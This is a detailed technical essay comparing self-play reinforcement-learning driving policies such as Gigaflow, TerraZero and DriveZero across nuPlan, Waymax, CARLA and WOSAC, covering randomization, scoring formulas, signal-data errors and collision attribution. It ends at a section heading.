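*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report by the car maker Xiaomi EV, contains an experiment that removes some of the randomness from training. Its driving policy learns in scenes from nuPlan. In the self-play version, the policy controls its own car and up to ten others, while the remaining road users follow rules or replay recordings. The developers trained this version with and without three perturbations:

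- history dropout, which randomly withholds part of the information about past motion
- dynamics noise, which disturbs the way the vehicle moves
- front-vehicle braking, in which a car ahead suddenly brakes at up to 10 m/s² until it stops

They also switched a separate data augmentation on and off, which gives four combinations. The scores are averages over six nuPlan tests, which use val14 and two other sets of scenes, each run once with reactive traffic and once with replayed traffic.

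| | No augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbations | 93.11 | 92.24 |
| All three perturbations | 92.29 | 92.40 |

Without augmentation, the perturbations lowered the average score by 0.82 points. Almost all of the loss came from the two smaller sets, Test14-hard and Test14-random, where scores fell by 0.9 to 1.5 points. On val14, the score rose by 0.06 with replayed traffic and fell by 0.18 with reactive traffic. The smaller sets have 272 and 261 scenes, so one complete failure in place of a typical success lowers the score by about 0.35 points. The drop in each of those tests is therefore equivalent to two to four more failed scenes.

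A difference this small could be due to chance. The developers report one run for each combination and choose the best saved version of each, which adds noise. Only the run without perturbations or augmentation stands out, while the other three scores lie within 0.16 points of one another. If perturbations and augmentation had independent effects, the run with both should have scored about 91.4, but it scored 92.40. Either each change cancels most of the other's harm, or the best run was partly lucky. Repeating each run several times would show which explanation is right.

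The experiment is also weak evidence about the randomization in Gigaflow and TerraZero. None of the three perturbations changes vehicle size or traffic signals. Noise in a vehicle's motion differs from a coefficient that stays fixed for an episode and which the policy receives as an input. Only the sudden braking has a close counterpart in Gigaflow. Because the developers switched all three perturbations on or off together, the result cannot show which of them did any harm.

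The tests also don't measure every skill that a policy might learn from the perturbations. Reactive cars in nuPlan follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which does not make a car stop abruptly without a reason, so practice with such stops is unlikely to improve scores. The developers make a similar point about self-play, which they use for real vehicles even though it brought no consistent benefit on nuPlan.

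Another of Xiaomi's experiments shows that the nuPlan score could be misleading in a test of random signals. Giving the policy the state of the traffic lights raised all six scores by 0.3 to 1.9 points. Adding a training objective that discouraged running red lights then cut the violation rate from 3.88% to 2.03%, but it also lowered all six scores by 1.2 to 3.1 points, because nuPlan does not penalize running a red light. If random signals taught a policy to obey lights more reliably, training without random signals could therefore raise its nuPlan score. A fair experiment would have to count red-light violations separately, as *DriveZero* does.

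### How randomization can lower performance

Even if Xiaomi's result was partly chance, there are good reasons to expect too much randomization to hurt performance. One is that the policy has to prepare for hazards it cannot foresee. Suppose two cars are traveling at 15 m/s, and the one behind reacts after 0.2 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s². A 3 m gap is enough to avoid a collision if the car in front also brakes at 5 m/s², but the gap must be about 14 m if it brakes at 10 m/s².

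In Xiaomi's training, each car ahead has a 3% chance of becoming one that will brake this hard, and almost all of those do so within a 22-second episode. The policy cannot tell which cars they are. A crash costs a penalty of 1 and can forfeit up to 1 more in rewards for good driving, so preventing one with certainty is worth up to

0.03 × 2 = 0.06

per episode for each such car ahead. The policy therefore gains by hanging back as long as this costs it less than about 6% of the reward for good driving. In a test where no car brakes that hard, it pays this cost and gets nothing in return.

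Noisy observations have a similar effect. Suppose a quantity such as the speed of another car varies with variance σ², and training adds noise with variance τ² to the reading. The best linear estimate then moves away from the average by only a fraction

w = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

of what the reading suggests. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the speed itself, w is 0.8. A policy that has learned this discount will still apply it when the readings are accurate, and will react too weakly to an unusually fast or slow car.

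Randomization also slows learning. The training algorithm compares the returns of different actions, and random hazards make those returns more variable. Doubling the standard deviation of the returns quadruples the number of samples needed to detect a given difference between actions. Xiaomi's developers trained every self-play variant for the same 4,800 updates. The variants with perturbations may have been further from convergence, in which case longer training would have reduced the difference.

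Longer training would not recover the performance a policy loses by preparing for hidden hazards, because driving cautiously is the right choice in its training environment. Developers can reduce that loss by making the hazards rarer or milder, or by giving the policy information that helps it predict them, as conditioning does for a vehicle's own dynamics.

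## Zero-shot results on driving benchmarks

Gigaflow and TerraZero both outscored planners built for particular benchmarks, without further training for those benchmarks. How much we can infer from this about driving on new roads depends on what each policy had already encountered in training.

| Test | Policy | Score | Best rival in the same comparison | Maps | Other road users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
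| CARLA, three sets of routes | Gigaflow | 92–99 | 83–92 | Familiar family | New |
| val14 | Gigaflow | 93.8 | 92.2 | New | New |
| Waymax | Gigaflow | 99.16 | About 94.3 | New | New |
| WOSAC 2023 | Gigaflow | 0.619 | 0.659 | New | Mostly the policy itself |
| val14 | TerraZero | 94.19 | 93.8 | Familiar | Familiar |
| InterPlan | TerraZero | 70.87 | 63.66 | Familiar | Mostly familiar types |
| WOSAC 2023 | TerraZero, Waymo maps | 0.632 | 0.619 | Familiar dataset | The policy itself |
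| WOSAC 2023 | TerraZero, nuPlan maps | 0.625 | 0.619 | New | The policy itself |

Gigaflow's WOSAC comparison includes models trained on Waymo recordings, while TerraZero's includes only methods that use no human driving data. Neither system trained on the official scoring rules, but their rewards penalize many of the same things, such as collisions, leaving the road and harsh acceleration.

### CARLA

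Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran Gigaflow three times on each of three published sets of CARLA routes. They mainly compared it with a hand-written driver that Jaeger and colleagues built in 2023 as a teacher for camera-based policies. Both drivers receive a perfect map and the exact position of every road user. Entrants to the public CARLA leaderboard do not, so these scores are not comparable with leaderboard scores.

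| Routes | Gigaflow | Hand-written expert | Gigaflow's red-light rate | Expert's red-light rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard testing routes | 93 ± 1 | 90 ± 0 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| LAV | 99 ± 1 | 92 ± 9 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Longest6 | 92 ± 2 | 83 ± 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Gigaflow leads most clearly on Longest6, where it also hit other vehicles less than half as often as the expert. On the LAV routes, the expert's scores varied too much between runs to establish that Gigaflow leads.

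The red-light rates matter because CARLA is the only one of Gigaflow's driving tests that penalizes running a red light. Gigaflow ran red lights no more often than a driver programmed to obey them, and far less often than CARLA's built-in autopilot, whose rate was 1.84 on Longest6. So training with random, uncoordinated signals did not stop the policy from obeying CARLA's signals. Without a version trained on regular signals for comparison, we can't tell whether the randomization helped.

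The developers do not name the CARLA towns they trained on, so the test routes may follow the same streets. Even so, Gigaflow left the road more often than the expert. Its off-road rate was 0.64 on the testing routes and 0.24 on Longest6, while the expert's was zero on both.

### Gigaflow on val14

Gigaflow scored 93.8 on val14, with a spread of ±0.11. The best earlier planners in the comparison were Diffusion-ES (92.2), which searches among trajectories proposed by a generative model, and PDM-Hybrid (92.1), which combines a rule-based planner with a learned one. Across 1,118 scenes, Gigaflow's 1.6-point lead over Diffusion-ES is equivalent to about 18 fewer complete failures.

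Most of the improvement over PDM-Hybrid was in progress and comfort:

| Component | Gigaflow | PDM-Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 93.6 | 90.2 |
| Comfort | 96.4 | 94.8 |
| No at-fault collision | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| Time to collision | 93.8 | 93.5 |
| Direction of travel | 99.6 | 99.9 |

The result is good evidence of generalization because the maps, traffic and scoring rule were all new to the policy. Some of its rivals had an advantage. PDM-Closed, the rule-based relative of PDM-Hybrid, simulates candidate paths for its own car and picks the best. It computes their speeds with the Intelligent Driver Model, which also controls the surrounding cars in the test. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) points out that PDM-Closed also ranks the paths with a copy of the benchmark's metric.

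The same study suggests that a score near 90 is not hard to reach. On the version of val14 in which other cars replay their recordings, a textbook planner that compares candidate paths along the route by its own criteria, not the benchmark metric, scored 90.0, and PDM-Closed scored 2.8 points more. Leading planners therefore differ by only a few points, and small differences in comfort or progress can change their order.

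Wu and colleagues report that repeating a human driver's recorded path scores only 82.05 on the reactive version. In *DriveZero*, the human path scores 93.53 when all the other cars replay their recordings too. The recorded driver was responding to real traffic, so the path no longer fits once simulated cars behave differently. Beating this replay therefore doesn't show that a planner drives better than a person, who would have adjusted to the simulated cars.

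A higher score can also come with rougher driving. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) compared Plan-R1, a learned planner, before and after reinforcement learning. The later version had a higher val14 score and made more progress, but its jerk peaks also increased. The study reproduced PDM-Closed's published reactive score to within 0.01 points, so the scores are stable, but it is unclear what a gain of a point or two means for driving quality.

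### Waymax and its combined score

Waymax is a second, much larger test on unfamiliar maps. Gigaflow collided in 0.43% of scenes and left the road in 0.43%. The best earlier learned policy, trained by behavior cloning, collided in 4.59% and left the road in 1.11%. That policy comes from the paper that introduced Waymax, so it was probably easier to beat than the specialized planners on val14.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues combine these results into one score, which they define as

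progress = min(Σ dₛ / Σ hₛ, 1)

success = 1 − (1/N) Σ cₛoₛ

score = progress × success

Here dₛ is the distance the policy drives in scene s, hₛ is the distance the human drove, and N is the number of scenes. The indicator cₛ is 1 if the scene contains a collision and 0 otherwise, and oₛ is defined the same way for leaving the road.

The formula for success contains an error. The product cₛoₛ equals 1 only when a scene contains both a collision and a road departure. A policy that crashed in every scene but always stayed on the road would have a perfect success rate. The intended formula is presumably

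success = (1/N) Σ (1 − cₛ)(1 − oₛ)

which counts a scene as a success only if neither event occurs.

Gigaflow's reported score of 99.16 fits this corrected version, which would give a close 99.14 if the two events never occurred in the same scene. The printed formula would give at least 99.57, because at most 0.43% of Gigaflow's scenes can contain both events. The mistake therefore seems to affect only the printed equation and not the result.

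The comparison scores are less certain. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did not have the earlier policies' results for individual scenes, so they made two assumptions. They credited the earlier policies with full progress, which can only raise their scores. They also assumed that collisions and road departures never coincide, which can only lower them. This gives behavior cloning a score of

100 − 4.59 − 1.11 = 94.30

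If every road departure had instead coincided with a collision, the score would be 95.41, still well below Gigaflow's. Under the same two assumptions about overlap, the score for replayed human driving is between 99.07 and 99.39. Gigaflow's 99.16 lies inside that range, so it is unclear from the combined score which of the two did better.

Gigaflow also drove faster than the recorded humans, covering 6.8% more distance in total. Its average progress per scene was 146% of the human's, because scenes where the human barely moves inflate an average of ratios. If the human drives 2 m in one scene and 80 m in another, while the policy drives 6 m and 80 m, the average ratio is 200%, although the policy drives only 5% farther overall. The combined score uses total distance and caps progress at 100%, so the extra speed neither raises nor lowers it. Gigaflow's average distance from the human path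 was 5.87 m, compared with 2.26 m for behavior cloning.

### TerraZero on val14 and InterPlan

TerraZero scored 94.19 on val14, 0.39 points above Gigaflow, a gap equivalent to four or five failed scenes. TerraZero avoided at-fault collisions in 99.02% of scenes, compared with 98.4% for Gigaflow, while Gigaflow made slightly more progress. PDM-Closed scored 92.13 in the same comparison.

The higher score is weaker evidence of generalization. TerraZero's policy trained on nuPlan scenes from the same four cities, and nuPlan's maps cover the whole area where the recording vehicles drove, so the policy had probably trained on many of the test streets. It had also trained among cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model. Wu and colleagues describe val14 as a test of familiar types of situation.

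A newer policy, DriveRL from *DriveZero*, scored 94.25 on val14 in September 2026. This version trained without self-play in nuPlan scenes with replayed and rule-based traffic, so val14's maps and traffic were familiar. Adding a search before each action, which samples up to 64 options and simulates each for one second, raised the score to 94.53. A policy can therefore reach a top score on val14 without self-play among randomly placed vehicles. Gigaflow's result is more impressive, because it came within half a point of DriveRL's score without search and had not seen the maps.

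TerraZero's lead over CaRL, another reinforcement-learning planner, depends on which CaRL score one uses. Wu and colleagues list 90.60, while *DriveZero* lists 93.12. Neither explains the difference, which is more than six times TerraZero's lead over Gigaflow.

TerraZero's lead is larger on InterPlan. It scored 70.87 on the official 80 scenes, compared with 63.66 for the best earlier planner, SPDM, which extends PDM-Closed with more candidate paths. The 7.2-point gap is equivalent to only about six failures, but results on the larger set of 335 scenes support the ranking. TerraZero scored 71.31 there, compared with 61.82 for the best earlier learned planner, a difference equivalent to about 32 failures.

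*ExecDiffuser* (2026), an imitation-based planner, scored about 87 on val14 but only 38.35 on InterPlan, which illustrates how much harder InterPlan is for planners that learn from ordinary recordings. SHRED scored 67.50 on InterPlan, which suggests that more than one trained network can do well on it.

Wu and colleagues attribute TerraZero's result to the hazards they generate in training, which is plausible because ordinary recordings contain few such hazards. The result is good evidence that adding rare situations to training helps policies handle them, but it does not isolate the effect of randomizing vehicle size, dynamics or traffic signals.

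On the larger set, TerraZero was weakest on progress (67.1), followed by direction of travel (88.8). It avoided at-fault collisions in about 95.5% of scenes. These figures suggest that the policy often waited behind an obstacle instead of passing it. Some tasks, such as overtaking against oncoming traffic, require the car to enter the opposite lane, which may explain part of the lost direction score.

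SPDM's results depend heavily on the number of candidate paths. With 15, it scored 92.28 on val14 and 42.00 on InterPlan. With 60, it scored 91.60 and 63.66. Wu and colleagues treat this need for tuning as a drawback and emphasize that one TerraZero network leads on both tests. However, they also choose TerraZero's conditioning inputs separately for each benchmark. The fairest comparison is therefore with SPDM's best setting on each test, and TerraZero still scores higher on both.

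### Realism on WOSAC

Gigaflow's realism score of 0.619 is harder to interpret than its driving scores. In the 2023 edition of WOSAC, leaving every road user stationary scores 0.501 and replaying the human recordings scores 0.722. Gigaflow's score is 53% of the way from the first to the second. The best model trained on Waymo recordings, InteractionFormer, scored 0.659, which is 71% of the way.

Gigaflow nevertheless outscored several models trained on Waymo recordings, including MTR+++ (0.608), without having seen the maps or any human driving. The comparison is approximate because Gigaflow was tested on the validation scenes and most of the other models on a separate test set.

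The component scores show where the policy drives differently from people. It scored 0.26 for forward speed, while the leading imitation models scored between 0.43 and 0.48. Its collision score was high at 0.947, but the same as that of stationary traffic, so avoiding collisions contributes little to Gigaflow's advantage over that baseline.

TerraZero scored 0.632 after training on Waymo maps and 0.625 after training on nuPlan maps. Wu and colleagues call both results zero-shot because the Waymo-trained policy had not seen the validation scenes. But those scenes come from the same dataset as its training maps, so only the nuPlan-trained policy was tested on maps from a new source.

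Changing the map source lowered the score by 0.007, which may overstate the effect because the nuPlan version had less training. Most of the visible difference was in forward speed, where the score fell from 0.27 to 0.22. In the 2024 edition, which scores pedestrians and cyclists separately, the two versions scored 0.688 and 0.686. SPACeR, a self-play method anchored to a model of human driving, scored 0.729 for these road users.

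These results fit the transfer study and share its limitation, since both versions trained with randomization.

TerraZero's lead over Gigaflow is also small, at 0.013 for its better version. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that adding random noise to the simulated positions, to imitate sensor errors, improved their result by two points, presumably 0.02 on this scale. A small adjustment to the output can thus matter as much as the difference between the two training systems.

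### Choices made at test time

Developers can adapt a network to a benchmark without changing its weights by choosing the reward weights and vehicle parameters it receives as inputs.

Gigaflow has 12 adjustable reward settings. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues publish the values they used for their long self-play test but not for the benchmarks. TerraZero's driving policy was trained with random values for at least seven reward weights and four dynamics coefficients, but Wu and colleagues do not list the values they chose for each benchmark. Neither group reports how many sets of values it tried.

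Suppose that a developer tries 20 settings that are really equally good, and that random variation in the score has a standard deviation of 0.11, the spread reported for Gigaflow on val14. The best of the 20 scores will exceed their true average by about

1.87 × 0.11 ≈ 0.2 points

on average. This is half of TerraZero's lead over Gigaflow. It is too small to explain Gigaflow's lead over the earlier specialists, but settings that suit the scoring rule could produce a larger gain than chance alone.

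For example, lowering the red-light weight makes Gigaflow more likely to run red lights. This could raise its score on val14, which rewards progress and ignores red-light violations, but it would bring penalties on CARLA. There is less room to adjust TerraZero this way because its red-light penalty was the same for every vehicle throughout training. Reporting the red-light weight and the number of violations alongside the val14 score would show whether a policy had gained progress by running red lights.

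In Waymax, Gigaflow receives the human driver's recorded endpoint as an intermediate goal, followed by two more goals 50 and 100 m farther on. The extra goals presumably keep the car from slowing down at the end of the scene, since Gigaflow counts a final goal as reached only below 3 m/s. The recorded endpoint indicates which way to turn, as a navigation system would, but it can also reveal which lane the human chose.

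In WOSAC, the developers give Gigaflow no recorded destination. They sample possible goals from the map and favor those for which the critic predicts a high return. This tests more strictly whether the policy can produce realistic traffic by itself, but a simulated car may turn left where the human went straight.

Wu and colleagues generate TerraZero's goals and routes on val14 and InterPlan to match its training, but leave the scoring unchanged. Matching the training setup avoids penalizing the policy for an unfamiliar input format, but also removes one kind of novelty from the test.

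To produce the path that nuPlan requires, Gigaflow simulates the next 0.3 seconds with its own policy controlling every road user. Other cars don't actually drive like Gigaflow, but the resulting error has little time to grow before the next update, so the policy can still react when a rule-based car departs from the forecast.

Developers could reduce the uncertainty about these choices by selecting all settings on separate scenes and fixing them before the test. They could also publish the score for one default setting across all benchmarks. The difference between the selected-setting and default-setting scores would measure how much of the result comes from adapting the inputs to each test.

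## Performance on data derived from real sensors

The nuPlan and Waymax scenes come from recordings of real vehicles and contain errors. Some traffic lights have the wrong color or none, and some objects appear suddenly. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues present Gigaflow's high scores as evidence that it copes with such errors, although its training included only simple noise. The scores are better evidence that it copes with errors in objects and maps than with errors in traffic lights, because neither benchmark penalizes running a red light.

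### From recordings to scenes

*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes how nuPlan was built. Thirty-one cars, each with eight cameras and five lidars (sensors that measure distance with laser pulses), recorded 1,282 hours of human driving. People annotated the maps. A neural network found objects in the lidar data and drew a box around each one. A tracker linked the boxes over time, and a second network used each vehicle's whole track to refine the estimates of its position, heading, size and speed.

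The software processed the recordings after the drive, so it could use later frames to interpret earlier ones. A tracker registers an object only after several detections. Objects therefore appear late when a tracker runs during a drive, but nuPlan's tracker backdates each object to its first detection. The offline detector averaged 74.9 on F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed and false objects, compared with 64.1 for a lighter detector of the kind that runs on a car. Many errors remain, including a few pedestrians and cyclists recorded as moving at impossible speeds.

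Processing cannot recover an object that the sensors never detected. A parked van may hide a pedestrian until the recording car has almost passed the van. If the simulated car drives faster than the recording car did, it can reach the van before the pedestrian enters the data, and the pedestrian then appears directly in front of it. Gigaflow travels farther than the human drivers in Waymax, so it should encounter this problem more often.

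Maps also have errors, such as the missing roads and misplaced road edges in the Waymo data. When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues checked the Waymo recordings used in WOSAC, the recording car overlapped another object in 0.48% of scenes and left the road in 1.27%. If the overlaps were all real, the car would have crashed about every 28 minutes, so most of these events must be reconstruction errors.

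### Errors in the traffic lights

nuPlan infers the color of each light from the movement of traffic. If vehicles are crossing the junction along a lane's path, the software marks that lane's light green. If vehicles approaching the junction are stationary or braking, it marks the light red. If it finds no vehicles, it marks the light unknown. It makes no distinction between yellow and green.

Because this method infers the state of traffic lights from how vehicles move, it can label a red light green when a driver runs it, or a green light red when a blocked junction holds up the queue. It also has to estimate when each light changed, because drivers take a moment to react.

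Karnchanachari and colleagues checked the method on about 1,000 frames they had labeled by hand. It was right 68.7% of the time, compared with 66.4% for a standard camera-based detector not trained on nuPlan images. It also supplied a color for 5.2 times as many lights as the detector. The accuracy figure does not separate wrong colors from unknown ones, so we can't tell how often nuPlan records a red light as green.

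Waymo's signal data come from the recording car's cameras, which mostly capture the lights facing that car. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset*, examined more than 360,000 scenes with signalized junctions and found that 71.7% of the signal states were missing or unknown. At one four-way junction, the data gave a color for only three of eight movements. At another, several cars crossed the stop line at speed while the data listed their light as red.

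In 15.7% of the scenes, at least one vehicle crossed while its light was recorded as red. Yan and colleagues reduced this to 2.9% by inferring the colors from vehicle movements and then choosing the closest combination that a standard US signal plan allows. The reduction exaggerates the method's accuracy, because they checked the colors against the same movements they had used to infer them. In a fairer check on a simulated junction, they hid about 80% of the signal states on the other approaches and corrupted 5% of the observed ones, and the method recovered more than 96% of the true colors.

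The 15.7% is a share of scenes, not of individual lights. One wrong light is enough to count a whole scene, and a driver who actually runs a red light can make a correct light look wrong. However, a wrong color on an empty road goes undetected.

A light can also have the right color but be assigned to the wrong lane. *Semantic Map Learning of Traffic Light to Lane Assignment* (2023) identified 20 such mistakes in another driving dataset, from Lyft. In one case, a car following the map would have turned left even when the light for that turn was red.

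### Missing lights and wrong colors

In Gigaflow's training, about half of the traffic lights are absent in any episode, so the policy gets a lot of practice at entering junctions without one. If a recorded light has no known color and the test software leaves it out, the policy treats the junction as one without a light, waiting for a gap in traffic and then going. It may run a real red light, but it is unlikely to hit a car that it can observe.

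A wrong traffic light color is a different problem, because in Gigaflow the color the policy observes always determines its penalty. The policy is therefore never trained on lights that appear green but are really red.

| Error in the data | Likely response | Effect on nuPlan score | Effect on a real road |
|---|---|---|---|
| No color | Enters when the way is clear | Usually none | May run a red light |
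| Green instead of red | Enters when the way is clear | None without a collision or near miss | Runs a red light |
| Red instead of green | Stops | Loses progress | Holds up traffic |

Random, uncoordinated signals do offer some protection against a false green, because they teach the policy to check for cross traffic. But they also remove a clue that could expose the error. Suppose that 5% of the green lights a policy observes are really red. At a coordinated junction, suppose also that cross traffic is flowing 80% of the time when the policy's light is red and 2% of the time when it is green. If the policy observes a green light and flowing cross traffic, the probability that its light is really red is

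0.05 × 0.80 / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.68

In Gigaflow, cross traffic is about as common on green as on red, so seeing it leaves the probability that the light is red near 5%. The policy would let the cross traffic pass and then drive through the red light.

A designer could teach the policy to use this clue by training it at coordinated junctions and occasionally giving it the wrong signal color, while basing the penalty on the true color. Neither Cusumano-Towner and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues describe doing this.

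### Noise, unseen vehicles and missing map points

Gigaflow also prepares the policy for imperfect data by adding noise to the information it receives about its own vehicle and to the vehicle's motion. The policy has no memory, so it can't average several noisy readings and has to drive with enough margin to allow for the error.

The policy also observes only the 20 nearest road users, even when the simulated world contains 150. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues do not simulate occlusion directly but say that this limit gets the policy used to incomplete information. However, the limit removes only the most distant road users, whereas a parked van can hide a pedestrian a few meters away. Gigaflow's inattentive drivers occasionally fail to detect nearby vehicles, but the policy does not train on their experience, so it does not learn from them to allow for road users it may have missed.

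The random removal of 40% of road-edge points and 50% of lane points has a similar limitation. If each point disappears independently, the probability of losing ten particular road-edge points in a row, or about 10 m of curb, is

0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001

Training therefore mostly produces small, scattered gaps. A recorded map is more likely to lack a whole stretch of road.

Training with noise does not always help. Karnchanachari and colleagues tested UrbanDriver, a planner that imitates human drivers, with noise based on the difference between offline and onboard detections. Its score fell from 0.67 to 0.64. A version trained with the noise was less sensitive to it but scored lower in both conditions, with 0.60 without noise and 0.59 with it. Noise may affect self-play training differently, since the policy can practice recovering from its errors.

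TerraZero's results suggest that observation noise is unnecessary for a high val14 score. Its noise model is off by default, and Wu and colleagues do not list noise among the randomizations they used for their driving policy.

### Gigaflow's collisions

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed every collision in their nuPlan and Waymax tests and judged the causes themselves.

| Test | Cause, according to the developers | Collisions |
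|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, 1,118 scenes | Invalid start or sensor noise | 9 |
| | Replayed pedestrian walked into the car | 4 |
| | Another road user ran a red light | 2 |
| Waymax, 44,097 scenes | Behavior of rule-based vehicles | 104 |
| | Scene began with a collision | 78 |
| | Gigaflow at fault, and collision avoidable | 5 |

These judgments greatly affect the collision rate. Gigaflow had 187 collisions in Waymax, about one every 31 minutes of driving, but the developers considered only five to be its fault, or about one every 20 hours. Even for those five, they mention contributing factors such as perception errors and aggressive driving by the simulated traffic.

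Independent evidence supports some of the attributions. The planner paper *CaRL* (2025) also reports that nuPlan has unavoidable simulation errors. In the developers' own WOSAC analysis of Waymo scenes, the recording car was in a collision in 0.21% of scenes even when they kept every road user stationary, so those collisions must have existed from the start. That rate is close to the 0.18% of Waymax scenes (78 of 44,097) in which they blamed the starting positions.

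Blaming the rule-based vehicles is more subjective. A car that swerves into Gigaflow's path may have caused the collision, but a better driver might still have avoided it. The same applies to the two nuPlan collisions with road users who ran red lights, since Gigaflow's training includes many such drivers. Researchers could test whether these collisions were avoidable by replaying the final seconds and searching for actions that would have prevented them.

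nuPlan also has an automatic rule for assigning fault, which excuses a car that is stationary or hit from behind. Gigaflow's score of 98.4 for avoiding at-fault collisions is equivalent to about 18 failed scenes. Even if the rule blamed Gigaflow for all 15 collisions, they could not lower the score that far, so the two figures probably come from different runs. The rule clearly holds Gigaflow responsible for more collisions than its developers do, though it can't recognize a pedestrian who appears inside the car as an error in the data.

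The developers published videos of all the collisions, so others can check their judgments. They did not review competing planners' collisions in the same way, so removing excusable collisions only from Gigaflow's total would make any comparison unfair.

### Whether random signals help on nuPlan

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that learning to handle arbitrary traffic lights "helps significantly" on benchmarks such as nuPlan, but they do not support this with a nuPlan score for a policy trained on regular signals. Their ablation study adds up the errors from three benchmarks, so it doesn't show the effect on nuPlan alone.

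The scoring formula makes the claim harder to assess. For each scene, nuPlan calculates

score = M × (5T + 5P + 4S + 2C) / 16

Here T is time to collision, P is progress compared with the human driver, S is compliance with the speed limit and C is comfort, each between 0 and 1. M is the product of four factors: avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area, driving in the correct direction and making minimum progress. The formula has no term for red lights.

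Suppose a human drove 60 m through a green light that nuPlan wrongly records as red. A policy that stops after 20 m has a P of about 0.33, so its score is at most 0.79. A policy that starts at the stop line and stays there fails the minimum-progress test and scores zero. A policy that ignores the light can score 1, even when the light really is red, as long as the policy doesn't get too close to other vehicles in that case.

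Random signals could therefore raise the nuPlan score by helping the policy handle missing lights, as the developers suggest, or by making it rely less on lights in general, including correct ones. Only the first would be an improvement on a real road.

The size of the effect is uncertain as well. In *DriveZero*, giving a policy the signal states raised its nuPlan scores by at most 1.9 points, so the data are useful despite their errors. But a policy that obeys every false red light could do worse than one with no signal information, so the effect of randomization could exceed 1.9 points.

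Yan and colleagues have published their corrected signals for the Waymo scenes, which makes a better experiment possible. Researchers could train one policy with random signals and another with regular ones, then run both on the original and corrected data. If randomization makes a policy robust to signal errors, the policy trained with random signals should change its behavior less between the two versions. Counting violations against the corrected colors would show whether it also runs more red lights than the other policy.

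### What the recordings leave out

Neither benchmark includes raw camera or lidar data, so neither tests the perception system that a real car needs. That system has to work in real time, without later frames. Its errors also tend to persist, since a pedestrian who is hard to detect in one frame is usually hard to detect in the next. Training with noise that changes independently at every step prepares a policy poorly for such errors. nuPlan also excludes night driving and heavy rain, because they would reduce the quality of its labels.

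The tests leave out the time that perception takes. A car moving at 15 m/s travels 3 m in 0.2 seconds, so a policy acting on information that old will misjudge the distance to a stationary obstacle by 3 m. Peng and colleagues varied the delay between actions when training their robot arm, but Cusumano-Towner and colleagues do not list delay among the things they randomize.

The other road users, many of whom follow recorded paths, also react less than real people would. *nuPlan-R* (2025) partly addresses this by rebuilding nuPlan with road users that respond to one another and to the tested car. It also adds a success rate, the share of scenes with a score above zero, but a policy can run a red light without lowering this rate.

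More realistic reactions could make the tests easier or harder. A real pedestrian would probably have stopped before walking into Gigaflow's stationary car. But real drivers might misread what the car was about to do, and brake or change lanes as a result. Vehicles that follow a fixed path and a simple speed rule don't reproduce such mistakes.

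## Reproductions and tests of driving behaviour

Sisask and colleagues, at the University of Tartu, applied a training method much like Gigaflow's to the map of a real city. Their better policy hit other cars in CARLA about as rarely as Gigaflow, but it drove through stop signs and red lights and scored far lower. In a separate benchmark, a self-play policy that almost never hit copies of itself hit other kinds of drivers several times as often. Both results involve behaviour that randomizing vehicles and signals does not determine, such as who goes first at a junction.

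### The Tartu recipe

The Tartu group wants to run a policy on a physical car in Tartu, so it trained on a detailed map of the city and did not try to match Gigaflow's scores. It used PufferDrive, a public simulator for self-play, to train two small networks. The Deep Sets network encodes each nearby object separately, keeps the largest value of each feature across objects, and has a memory. The Transformer lets the encodings of different objects influence one another but receives information only about the current moment.

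| | Gigaflow | Tartu |
|---|---|---|
| Maps | 128 variants of eight artificial maps, 136 km in all | One real city, 436 km of lanes |
| Vehicles per scene | 1–150 | 32, plus up to 48 stationary ones |
| Longest episode | 6 minutes | 40 seconds |
| Vehicle sizes | 0.8–7 m long | From a bicycle to a bus |
| Random dynamics | Four coefficients, known to the policy | Three, hidden from the policy |
| Network | About 6 million parameters, with critic | About 0.6 million |
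| Hardware | Eight graphics processors, under 10 days | One newer processor, 8–10 days |
| Driving experience | About 9,500 years | 630 years (Deep Sets), 57 years (Transformer) |

The figure for Gigaflow comes from its trillion steps of 0.3 seconds each. The Transformer's 57 years equal only about 6 billion such steps, and Gigaflow's vehicles still could not merge across several lanes after a billion steps.

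The three hidden quantities are tire grip, the strength of the steering response and the strength of the acceleration response. Grip varies between 0.7 and 1.3 times the force of gravity. At 15 m/s, the tightest curve a car can follow has a radius of 18 m with the best grip and 33 m with the worst. The two responses vary by only 10% either way, yet Sisask and colleagues report that without this variation their policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, because they steered too much or too little. This is the most direct evidence so far that randomizing dynamics helps a policy transfer to an unfamiliar simulator, although the group gives no scores for the policies trained without the variation.

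### Scores beside Gigaflow's

| | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA testing routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 18 | 23 | 92 |
| Route completed, testing routes | 56% | 84% | 97% |
| Red-light rate, testing routes | 1.18 | 2.20 | 0.01 |
| Stop-sign rate, testing routes | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Waymax combined score | 93.61 | 96.35 | 99.16 |

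Most of the Transformer's deficit on the testing routes comes from infractions. It completed an average of 84% of each route, so without infractions it would have scored about 84.

Gigaflow also has an advantage on CARLA because it trained on maps from the same family. Waymax is a fairer comparison because its roads were new to both systems. The Transformer failed in about 3.7% of Waymax scenes and Gigaflow in about 0.8%. The Transformer still outscored the best earlier learned policy, at about 94.3. Of the 56 Waymax failures the group reviewed, 45% came from leaving too little room beside the road edge or another vehicle. Another 20% involved a vehicle that appeared in front of or inside the policy's car, which no driver could have avoided.

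The policy failed to finish CARLA routes mainly because it took wrong turns, often when stopped vehicles blocked the way to its next waypoint. It also got stuck, sometimes when it pulled out to pass a car and neither it nor an oncoming vehicle gave way. In self-play, the other driver is a copy of the policy that has learned to help resolve such standoffs, but CARLA's rule-based cars wait.

### How the policy got around red lights

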